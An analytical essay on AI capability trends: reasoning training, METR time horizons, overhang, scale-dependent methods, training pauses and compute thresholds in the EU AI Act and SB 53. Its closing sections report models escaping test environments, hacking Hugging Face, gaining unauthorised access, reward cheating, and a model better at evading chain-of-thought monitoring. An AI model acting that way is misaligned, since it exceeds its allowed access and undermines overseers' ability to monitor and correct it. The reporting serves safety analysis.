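In the METR results that Epoch used, the horizon is 22 minutes for o1-preview, 39 minutes for o1 and 91 minutes for o3, which was released in April 2025. That is a fourfold increase in seven months, or a doubling about every three and a half months. METR originally estimated that the longer trend was a doubling every seven months.

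*METR time horizons*, a LessWrong post about METR's revised tests of 2026, describes a similar change, with annual growth in time horizons rising from about threefold before 2024 to about tenfold. The two measures agree fairly well. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on the ECI corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. At that rate, 6 points a year would mean that horizons grow by a factor of about 2.3 a year, and 14 points by a factor of about 7. This agreement is not independent confirmation, though, because both measures depend on how well models program.

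The time horizons do give one reason to doubt that o1 started the acceleration. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, another LessWrong post, points out that the faster trend seems to begin in February or March 2024 and includes several models without built-in reasoning. The early date could again be the effect of fitting two joined lines to a series with a jump, but the presence of those models is harder to explain this way. It suggests that something else was already improving in 2024.

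The estimates are also imprecise. The interval for o1-preview runs from 12 to 41 minutes, so wide that the data could miss a real step or suggest one that didn't happen. The tests can no longer measure the strongest models well, either. Globaia's overview of AI trends puts the longest horizon at roughly 17 hours in April 2026 and notes that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. The horizons can therefore show that progress sped up in 2024 and 2025, but not whether it has slowed since.

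The first of the two posts predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It argues that reinforcement learning started from a tiny share of spending on compute, so developers could increase it very quickly, but once it makes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. The ECI showed no sign of a slowdown by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 was almost exactly on the line fitted to earlier reasoning models. By then, however, other causes may have been supporting the pace. Globaia cites a November 2026 METR assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which estimated that progress at the company had about doubled.

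### How much pretraining the step was worth

Another measure of the step is how much more pretraining compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without reasoning training. Epoch AI's August 2025 article *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* calls this the compute-equivalent gain.

Epoch collected benchmark scores for a family of ordinary models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and estimates of the compute used to pretrain them. It fitted an S-shaped curve to these data and found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score. It then divided that figure by the compute of the reasoning model's ordinary counterpart to get the gain.

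Suppose that ordinary models score 30% with 10²⁴ calculations of pretraining, 50% with 10²⁵ and 70% with 10²⁶. If a model with 10²⁵ calculations scores 70% after reasoning training, the gain is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining calculations, because an ordinary model needs 10²⁶ to reach that score.

Epoch estimated that o1's improvement over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, would otherwise have required about 9 times as much pretraining. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, estimates on different tests ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably cost less than 20% more to train than their counterparts.

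These figures are rough. OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from its predecessor in more than reasoning training. Each curve is based on a handful of models, some of which may have been trained on the test questions. Epoch also left out other improvements in pretraining methods, and thinks this omission could make the estimates too low. The tenfold figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate for maths and science tests in late 2024 and early 2025, and it may not hold for later models.

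### Better training or longer answers

Reasoning models also use much more computation on each question, so not all of the gain comes from what they learned. Epoch could separate the two effects in Claude 3.7 Sonnet because users can turn its extended thinking on or off. With thinking off, the improvement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet must come from training. Turning thinking on then shows the effect of the extra computation.

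The two parts were about equal. If the total gain were tenfold, an even split would mean a factor of about 3.2 from each, since 3.2 × 3.2 is about 10.

The effects of training and extra computation can't be separated cleanly. Even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of the effect attributed to training also came from longer answers. With thinking on, it wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens as with thinking off. The gain from extra computation also depends on training, because a model has to be able to use that computation. For instance, voting over many answers had helped GPT-4o very little on AIME. Reasoning training seems to have been valuable largely because it made additional computation more useful.

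OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both of these more recent models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. On a test of professional workflows, GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). If these claims hold up, thinking for longer can't explain the latest gains, which must come from better training, a better base model or both.

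### Where the gains were largest

The size of the step depends heavily on the subject. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute-equivalent gain with its largest thinking budget was four times as large on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Epoch found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks for which it had suitable pairs of models, and improvements of more than 5 percentage points on most of the others.

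Reasoning models gained little on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative fiction. OpenAI found almost no benefit from o1-preview in personal writing and editing. Developers put most of their effort into mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, which helps explain these small gains. It doesn't explain every result, since o1 and two other reasoning models scored above GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which requires many original answers to open questions.

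The ECI probably exaggerates the general effect, since benchmark tasks tend to be well defined and have checkable answers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shows what OpenAI could achieve at the time with a larger model and no reasoning training. It scored 137.6 on the ECI, 8 points above the latest GPT-4o and 2 points above Epoch's trend line for models of its kind, so pretraining was still bringing gains. But it was only slightly ahead of o1-preview, which was five months older, and 5 points behind o1.

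GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and scored 12.4 points more than GPT-4.5. In a September 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Edelman, Denain and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. They attribute this to OpenAI's focus on scaling up post-training, the stages after pretraining, on a smaller model. If they are right, more total compute can't explain the progress between the two models. Better pretraining data or methods still could, because they can improve a base model without more compute. The estimate comes from outside OpenAI, and according to the article's title, GPT-6 probably won't follow the same pattern.

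Comparing the two models doesn't show whether a larger base model gains more from reasoning training, as the chess experiments suggest it would. To find out, OpenAI would have to give GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 the same reinforcement learning and publish both results.

### Larger base models in 2026

Developers may since have returned to pretraining larger models before applying reinforcement learning. In June 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which is related to its Mythos models, led a test of factual knowledge by 7 points, mainly because it answered more questions correctly. Among models whose size is public, accuracy on this test rises strongly with size. Artificial Analysis therefore inferred that Fable 5 could be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. This inference is reasonable because models learn facts mostly in pretraining,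 and larger ones can store more of them. However, better data could also raise the score.

By contrast, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on a version of the ECI limited to mathematics, but 164 on one limited to software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Heavy reinforcement learning on checkable problems could explain the strong mathematics, but so could a base model with more mathematics in its pretraining. Earlier experiments found that such pretraining makes reinforcement learning more effective.

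The scores of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra reflect both pretraining and reinforcement learning. To separate the two effects, a developer would have to publish the base model's pass@k on the same tests, the compute used in each stage, and ideally the results of applying the same reinforcement learning to an older base model. No public data allow this comparison for models of that size. The steeper slope since 2024 could therefore come from more reinforcement learning on similar base models, from better base models that gain more from it, or from a mix of the two that changed between releases.

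## Whether a method that arrives later brings a larger jump

Epoch's data suggest that reasoning training brought both a jump and faster progress afterwards. The jump may have been large because the method arrived late, after years of progress in pretraining had produced much stronger base models. If so, the later the next new method arrives, the larger the jump it should bring.

Some people argue that a method discovered later brings a larger jump, because pretraining keeps improving base models and a new method adds more to a better base model than to a weaker one. They call the unused potential that builds up in the meantime an overhang, which developers can quickly turn into capability once the missing method arrives. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, gives the example of a method worth a threefold increase in training compute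 today that might be worth a hundredfold increase if researchers find it later, when they train with more compute.

The second premise has some direct support. In the 2026 experiments with chess and OLMo 2, models with more pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. But the conclusion also requires that the method be almost fully effective when it is introduced, and that other methods have not already produced the gains it could bring.

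### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can separate the size of the jump from the level that AI reaches. Suppose base models score 20 in year 0 and improve by 10 points a year, and a new method adds half a point for every point the base score is above 20. In year 2 the base score is 40, so the method adds 10 points and brings the score to 50. In year 5 the base score is 70, so the method adds 25 points and brings the score to 95.

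| Year | Base model alone | Method found in year 2 | Method found in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | 50 | 65 | 50 |
| 4 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 5 | 70 | 95 | 95 |

Discovering the method in year 5 brings a jump of 25 points, two and a half times the 10-point jump in year 2, but both histories reach 95 in year 5. Developers who found the method in year 2 gain another 5 points in each of the next three years, which also adds up to 25. Delay makes the jump larger without raising the final level, and it leaves everyone with weaker models for three years.

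If the method adds a constant 10 points instead, the jump is 10 points whenever it arrives, and both histories reach 80 in year 5. Progress then continues at 10 points a year, whereas a growing gain raises the rate to 15. The faster progress on Epoch's index since 2024 fits a growing gain. But it would also fit a constant gain per unit of reinforcement learning, because developers kept increasing the amount they used.

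The final levels can differ if the discovery changes the research that follows. If better models help researchers improve pretraining, so that base models gain 11 points a year from year 2 onwards, the early history reaches 99.5 in year 5 instead of 95. If work on the new method instead takes people and chips away from pretraining, and base models gain only 9 points a year, the early history reaches 90.5. Such a shift is plausible, since people at OpenAI argued about how much computing power to move from other projects to reasoning.

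### Why a method arrives late

The method in the example appears suddenly and at full strength, which makes sense only if nobody had thought of it before. Researchers may also know of a method that does little until base models improve, or one that already works but nobody has tried on a large scale.

| Reason for the delay | What happens before | How the gain arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has thought of the method | No trials | In one step, which can grow with the delay |
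| Base models are too weak | Serious trials with small but growing gains | Gradually |
| Nobody has scaled the method up | Small trials with limited gains | As fast as developers increase spending |

A method that needs better base models may bring no jump. If researchers in the example try it every year, they see gains of 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 points, and the best score rises by a steady 15 points a year. Success on a single hard task can still appear suddenly, as it did in the table of 20-step problems. Scores on a broad test rise more gradually because its tasks become solvable at different times.

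A known method that nobody has scaled up has real unused potential, which any developer willing to pay for the scaling can realize. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander suggests why developers might not do so. He argues that the leading companies won't risk a different approach as long as larger language models keep bringing better results, and that if progress stalled, they would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already had.

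### Which explanation fits STaR and o1

GPT-f and STaR had learned from their own successful attempts before OpenAI applied the same idea to o1 in 2024. OpenAI may have added something important that it has kept secret, but the method DeepSeek published soon afterwards differed from earlier ones largely in scale.

Some of the progress clearly had to wait for better base models. GPT-J, the model used in the STaR experiments, at first solved hardly any grade-school problems, so it would probably have solved competition problems too rarely to learn from its successes. By contrast, the largest PaLM model already solved more than half of GSM8K in 2022. It was strong enough for reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics, but nobody published a large run with it.

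So with GPT-J, STaR needed a better model, while with PaLM, nobody had scaled the method up. By 2024 developers had removed both obstacles, and we can't tell from o1's results how much each had mattered. Noam Brown's remarks to Latent Space are consistent with both having mattered, since he thought base models had to reach a certain level but also that reasoning models could have come earlier.

The jump also looked more sudden from outside OpenAI than from inside, because the company developed the method privately. Brown had seen that it worked about ten months before the release of o1-preview.

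Given this history, the jump in 2024 mainly suggests that a known method can bring one when developers first give it a strong base model and a large budget, so it is a poor guide to methods nobody has thought of yet.

### Improvements that are worth more at larger scale

The best measurements of a benefit that grows with scale come from pretraining. Until 2017, the usual network for language modelling was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier tokens. The Transformer, which replaced it, lets each token use information from earlier tokens directly. GPT-3, PaLM and Qwen are all Transformers.

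In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on web text, then compared how much compute each design needed to reach the same loss. At a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the Transformer. At a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives a ratio of about 77.

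The ratio grows because the loss of the two designs falls at different rates. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, and fitted a power law to the remainder:

excess loss = A / C^α

C is the training compute, and A is a constant for each design. The exponent α is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To halve its excess loss, the Transformer needs about 1,700 times as much compute, and the LSTM about 31,000 times as much. The fitted values imply that each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

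Most improvements don't behave this way. When the researchers undid four later refinements of the Transformer, such as the way it represents word order, α barely changed, from 0.093 to 0.089. Most of these refinements reduce the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and they save a similar share at any scale, so discovering one later would not have made it more valuable.

The other improvement that grew with scale corrected earlier advice on how to use additional compute. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most of it on larger networks and relatively little on more text. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that developers should increase network size and the amount of text in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much compute the older advice wastes, and the table lists some of its values.

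| Compute under the older advice | Times as much as the Chinchilla rule needs |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ calculations | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

The two recommendations made no difference for training runs of 10¹⁹ calculations. Switching from the older one to the newer one brought a substantial gain at 10²⁴, larger than at 10²². These figures assume that developers followed the older advice exactly, but Gundlach and colleagues note that for many models, outsiders don't know which rule the developers used.

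### How far the measurements reach

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute of 2023 and estimate that the improvements they studied bring a total gain of a factor of 3,360 over an LSTM. The switch to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule for 3.7, and everything else for about 2.6. Steven Byrnes reads the research similarly in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He counts the Transformer itself, and perhaps another factor of 10 since 2018, as gains from the core learning algorithm.

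On these figures, a Transformer invented in 2023 would have brought a jump of several hundredfold, compared with about 77-fold in 2017. This applies measured exponents to the delay argument, but the numbers are uncertain because the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude of compute. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. An abstract for ICML by Gundlach and colleagues still gives the total as 6,930. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that such estimates could change by nearly a factor of 10 if some of their assumptions were relaxed.

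The LSTM may also look worse than it is. Researchers spent years learning how to train Transformers at scale, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. More careful tuning of the LSTM could narrow the gap.

Other work suggests that the list of scale-dependent improvements is too short. Gundlach and colleagues assign mixture-of-experts models a constant twofold saving. Forethought cites one paper that estimates a sevenfold saving at 10²² calculations and another that estimates a twentyfold saving at 10²⁰. Both papers find that the saving grows with compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* concludes that the most important innovations in DeepSeek-V3 work best at scale. DeepSeek's final training run took 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips.

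### Improvements that simply add up

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found much less evidence that improvements depend on one another. They combined seven published recipes for training a model, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2 in 2025, with seven collections of text from the same period, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ calculations, moving from the oldest to the newest text had the same effect as a 12-fold increase in compute, while the same move in recipes had the effect of a 3.7-fold increase.

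Predicting each score as the sum of one number for the recipe and one for the text accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. A better recipe therefore added roughly the same amount whichever text the model was trained on. This matches the constant gain in the worked example, where a method's later arrival doesn't change the size of the jump.

Patel and Han ran a small experiment and trained most combinations in the grid only once. They say they may have missed gains that appear only at larger scale. They also varied the text and the recipe within pretraining. Reinforcement learning may depend on the earlier stage in a way that a better pretraining recipe does not, because it can reinforce only solutions the base model already finds.

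Some improvements even lose value with scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text matters most for small models, since large ones have the capacity to learn from poor text as well. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper Forethought cites, claims that filtering helps when compute is limited, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, a filtering method discovered late would bring a smaller jump than one discovered early, or none.

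Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on reasoning probably depends strongly on scale, but finds no conclusive evidence. It says such training matters largely because models apply what they learn to unfamiliar tasks, which researchers have no agreed way to measure. Reinforcement learning also comes after several other stages, so a clean experiment would have to control many choices. The chess experiments dealt with the second difficulty by using a simplified setting, but they did not measure how well the models handled tasks unlike their training puzzles.

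### What makes jumps smaller

Developers usually keep improving a capable base model before a better training method arrives. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that developers apply after the initial training. These include better prompts, access to tools such as a web browser, scaffolding (programs that organise a model's work on a longer task) and ways of choosing among several solutions. They compared the techniques by estimating how much extra training compute would have brought the same benefit. Most were equivalent to increasing training compute more than 5-fold, and some to increasing it more than 20-fold, although any fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

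These techniques can provide part of the gain before a new method arrives. If prompting and tools already bring 15 of the 25 available points by year 5 in the worked example, the new method adds only 10 visible points. Gundlach and colleagues measured this kind of overlap in pretraining. The changes they tested would give a 21.7-fold saving over the LSTM if their separate gains multiplied, but together they gave only a 7.9-fold saving.

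For reasoning models, the gains from reinforcement learning overlapped only partly with those from earlier methods. Majority voting had barely helped GPT-4o on AIME, so it had provided little of the gain that reinforcement learning later brought. Epoch AI judged the improvement from reasoning training to be about as large as those from many earlier techniques, but perhaps useful on a wider range of tasks.

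A jump is also smaller if developers increase the new method's compute gradually. Suppose the 25-point gain requires a thousand times the compute of the first trial, and each tenfold increase adds the same number of points. A developer who increases compute tenfold with each release would then gain about 8 points in each of three releases. OpenAI's reasoning models partly followed this pattern, since o3 used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* describes how o3 improved on o1 as this growth continued.

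Alexander thinks future methods will take less time to scale up. He attributes most of the five years between the invention of the Transformer and ChatGPT to scaling. The data centres now exist, so any leading company could quickly give a new method a great deal of computing power. That makes a sudden jump more likely than in 2017, provided a company is willing to risk so much on a method it has tested only on small models.

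The size of the step also depends on the test. If the test in the worked example has a maximum score of 100, the step first grows with delay and then shrinks. It peaks at about 27 points after five years and four months, when the method raises the score from 73 to 100. In year 7, base models already score 90, so the method can add only 10 points, and in year 8 it adds nothing. A small step on a nearly saturated test therefore doesn't show that the method brought little new ability.

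Finally, researchers may notice a method while its gain is still small, which would prevent a long delay. Forethought argues that methods whose benefit grows with scale become harder to miss as compute grows. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat the LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-built one, and researchers could hardly overlook it.

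But a small early gain can also lead researchers to abandon a method. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important improvement may look modest in small experiments, and that some methods that help at large scale might even do harm at small scale. The Transformer's value was easy to recognise because it was already several times more efficient in models with a few million parameters. The Chinchilla rule was harder to find because it made no difference in training runs of 10¹⁹ calculations. Reinforcement learning on reasoning is probably more like the Chinchilla rule, because a team with a weak base model could have concluded that the method didn't work.

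### The dispute over unused potential

Today's models may have a lot of unused potential, but this is disputed. The argument that they do starts with cases where a little training brought out hidden abilities. A few thousand examples of long reasoning brought out much of what DeepSeek's base model could do in mathematics, and training 13 parameters did the same for a small Qwen model. The techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed also support the argument. If companies spend billions on larger models and far less on finding better ways to use them, cheap improvements should remain. The longer they neglect this work, the more a sudden increase in spending on it would improve the models.

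The same examples also support the opposing case, since researchers did find these improvements, mostly without a long delay. Sceptics can add that such jumps are rare elsewhere. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examined whether other technologies had leapt ahead after their development stopped while the things they depended on kept improving, and its short answer is no. A LessWrong discussion of the study gives land speed records as the closest case, but the pattern appeared only partially and did not last. The growth of the US navy between the world wars looked somewhat similar but seemed to have different causes.

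This evidence weakens the assumption that unused potential always turns into a jump, but it is of little use for judging undiscovered methods. The study covers technologies whose development stopped, where everyone already knows what to build. Most of these technologies also needed new factories or vehicles, whereas an AI company can move existing chips to a new method within weeks.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes argues that there is a fairly simple, undiscovered core of intelligence, and offers the human brain as proof that it exists. He thinks most researchers who focus on language models underestimate how much a system built on it could do. If he is right, no record of weak early versions would warn anyone of what was coming.

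A commenter replying to *Foom & Doom 1* doubts that the change would be so abrupt. The commenter argues that even a very different approach should take a reasonable amount of time to pass through various levels of usefulness and the range of human ability. It would probably first work only with enormous computing power, while the algorithm was still crude. Somebody would have used a much larger cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman system on a single gaming graphics card. Alexander also expects continuity, although he thinks companies could scale a new method quickly. He guesses that it would start where language models stop working and improve at the same rate.

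Byrnes's scenario also differs from the delay argument about reasoning, because a method that replaced language models altogether would have no base model to build on. Better pretraining would not make its first jump larger, but the chips that companies had bought for pretraining could.

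## What pauses in pretraining or in reinforcement learning leave behind

Developers can also stop using a method they already have. Because reinforcement learning builds on pretraining, the lasting effects of a pause depend on which of the two stops and whether research continues in the meantime.

### If pretraining stalls

Developers who stop pretraining larger models but continue reinforcement learning get better performance from the base models they have. The gains should eventually shrink as each model nears its performance limit.

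OpenAI came close to this situation in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that each earlier GPT model took roughly 100 times as much computation to train as the one before, and that continuing the trend would have required 10²⁷ calculations to pretrain GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch analyst Josh You estimated that a run that size would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments. Researchers had also found cheaper ways to improve models.

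Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index did not slow during this period. Either one company's pretraining stall of about a year was too short to exhaust the gains from reinforcement learning, or other improvements made up for it. Epoch's researchers expected OpenAI to return to larger pretraining with GPT-6. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI built Astra on its largest training run yet, with more than 100,000 chips, but not how much of that run was pretraining. Astra's score was almost exactly on the existing trend line, so if OpenAI did resume larger pretraining, it produced no visible jump.

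A longer stall could end more sharply. Developers would have bought more chips in the meantime, so they could skip several model sizes and apply a well-tested reinforcement learning recipe to a much larger base model. But a chip shortage would make the return gradual. By You's calculation, releasing a model 100 times larger every two years requires ten times as much computing capacity each year, which he called unrealistic.

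### If reinforcement learning stops

If developers pause reinforcement learning but continue pretraining, the potential gain from later reinforcement learning grows. New base models find correct solutions more often, but nobody trains them to do so reliably. When the pause ends, developers already have the training recipe, the problems and the automatic checks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used less than 4% as much compute as its pretraining, so a run of that relative size could realise the gain quickly. Developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning, which would make catching up slower.

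During a pause in reinforcement learning, developers could still get part of the gain by fine-tuning a new base model on solutions generated by an older reasoning model. DeepSeek did something similar when it trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier reasoning model. Such fine-tuning would reduce the jump in capability when reinforcement learning resumed, but it would also weaken any rule that restricted only reinforcement learning.

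Outsiders with access to the base models could estimate how much potential for gains from reinforcement learning was building up by measuring each model's pass@k, a forecasting method that Bansal and colleagues tested. This estimate could miss abilities that training adds beyond what sampling finds.

The return would be slower if the old training problems had become too easy to provide a signal, because developers would first have to find harder ones.

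### If all training stops

While no model is in training, researchers can keep inventing methods, writing training problems and improving software. When training resumes, developers can apply this work to the models they already have. Several improvements could then arrive together, though none would come from better base models, because no new ones would have been trained.

The techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed in 2023 and Epoch's later estimate for reasoning training suggest that the gains could be large, but researchers had tested all those methods on trained models. During a pause without training runs, they could not tell which new ideas work, and some methods show their value only at large scale. They would have to do some of that testing after the pause, so the gains would come more gradually. If the pause allowed small experiments, researchers would be better prepared,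 and the gains could come faster once it ended.

A pause that covers only training also leaves researchers able to use existing models in their work. In its account of how AI is changing its own work, OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher, ranked by use of coding agents, was using more than $600 of inference a day.

If research stops too, little builds up except hardware. Suppose companies install enough chips during the pause to triple the compute of their largest training run. With the exponent Gundlach and colleagues fitted to Transformers, this would lower the excess loss by about 10%. Companies could get that improvement at once by putting all the new chips into one run, or spread it over several releases. This situation is also the closest to the one AI Impacts studied, in which technologies rarely leapt ahead after their development had stopped.

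### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Both companies then suspended some of their training.

| Developer | What it suspended | Return |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | After two weeks, as announced on 18 August |
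| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 1 October, after 11 days |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Mostly by 31 August, after several weeks |

Pretraining may have continued in August while reinforcement learning stopped, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said so publicly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pause in reinforcement learning and does not mention pretraining. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as resuming "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" after the September pause, which again leaves it unclear whether pretraining had stopped. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security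 efforts* (2026) says that some researchers moved from pretraining or reinforcement learning to security work in the spring, but not that any pretraining run stopped.

The pauses also interrupted research. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls, so researchers could still test some methods.

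These pauses were too brief to show whether a pause produces a jump in scores. The Epoch index rises by 14 points a year, or about half a point in two weeks. Even if progress had stopped completely for two weeks and then caught up in a day, the jump would have been far smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score, which is about 3 points either way for Claude Fable 5.

Both companies resumed training in stages. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), some smaller experimental runs remained on hold after the large run restarted. Anthropic kept some high-risk environments out of training until staff could review them or engineers had improved the monitoring.

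The new safeguards add a lasting demand for compute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the model use it covers. If a reinforcement learning run used all its compute to generate and monitor attempts, it could generate about 17% fewer attempts than it could without monitoring. Where each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, as in the chess experiments, the loss is about 8% of the points gained from one such increase. Monitoring therefore slows progress after a pause slightly but doesn't prevent a large gain.

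Later releases don't show what the paused runs contributed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but the large run it had held back was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI lists the releases of GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, both during the second pause. Companies can keep releasing models they have already trained, so a short pause would mainly delay later models.

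GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the model scored 6.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own test of longer professional assignments, with 22% fewer output tokens. It is not publicly known whether the run that restarted in August produced this model. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new models that Anthropic and Google released within days of it, so the timing alone is poor evidence of a rebound at OpenAI.

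### How laws count later training

A jump in capability after a pause may need little additional compute, which is a problem for laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, further training by the same developer counts towards the total. A different company that modifies the model generally takes on a developer's duties for the modified version only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

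California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations for training a model, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers it covers must also publish information when they release a substantially modified version of such a model. But the law covers only developers that have used, or intend to use, that much compute themselves.

Suppose a company releases an open model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, and a second company spends a tenth as much on reinforcement learning. The second company stays below the European limit of one third, and the total of 3.3 × 10²⁵ is below the Californian threshold. If Epoch's rough tenfold estimate for reasoning training applied, the result would perform like an ordinary model pretrained with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. The original developer would still have duties in Europe, but the second company, which produced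 the improvement, would take on none under either compute rule.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows that this is realistic. If another company had trained it from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the reinforcement learning would have used about a ninth of the compute needed to reach the one-third limit.

Both laws work better when the original developer improves a model that is already above their thresholds. A lower limit for outside companies would cover more reasoning training, but also many harmless adaptations, such as fine-tuning a model on a firm's documents. Testing what the modified model can do would address the problem more directly. The European Commission can already designate a model as a systemic risk on grounds other than compute, but someone first has to notice that the model has improved.

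### Is the time worth a larger step?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in a February 2023 essay on planning for artificial general intelligence that reaching it sooner would probably mean slower progress afterwards, because less unused computing power would have built up. Critics of pauses add that a gain spread over several releases gives testers and governments more warning than the same gain in one release. If only some companies pause, their competitors can also catch up and pressure them to hurry when they resume.

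Supporters of a pause can accept that the next jump in capability will be larger and still prefer to wait. As the worked example of delay showed, a larger jump need not lead to a higher final level, and a pause gives people more time to prepare while models are weaker. How much this helps depends on what developers do with that time.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet, and the company fixed the flaws before resuming. In the spring, Anthropic had spent about a month repairing its reinforcement learning environments while it froze changes to those used in training. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, including rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

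Such repairs matter because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attack other systems. It had not behaved this badly before the training. A pause that gives developers time to repair rewards can therefore change what the model learns in the next round of training.

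The evidence that the 2026 pauses made models safer is mixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and had not verified the fixes. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as intended) but was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Supporters of pauses can reply that a few weeks are too short to solve such problems, though critics can argue that researchers need newly trained models to study them, which is partly why OpenAI continued its smaller runs.

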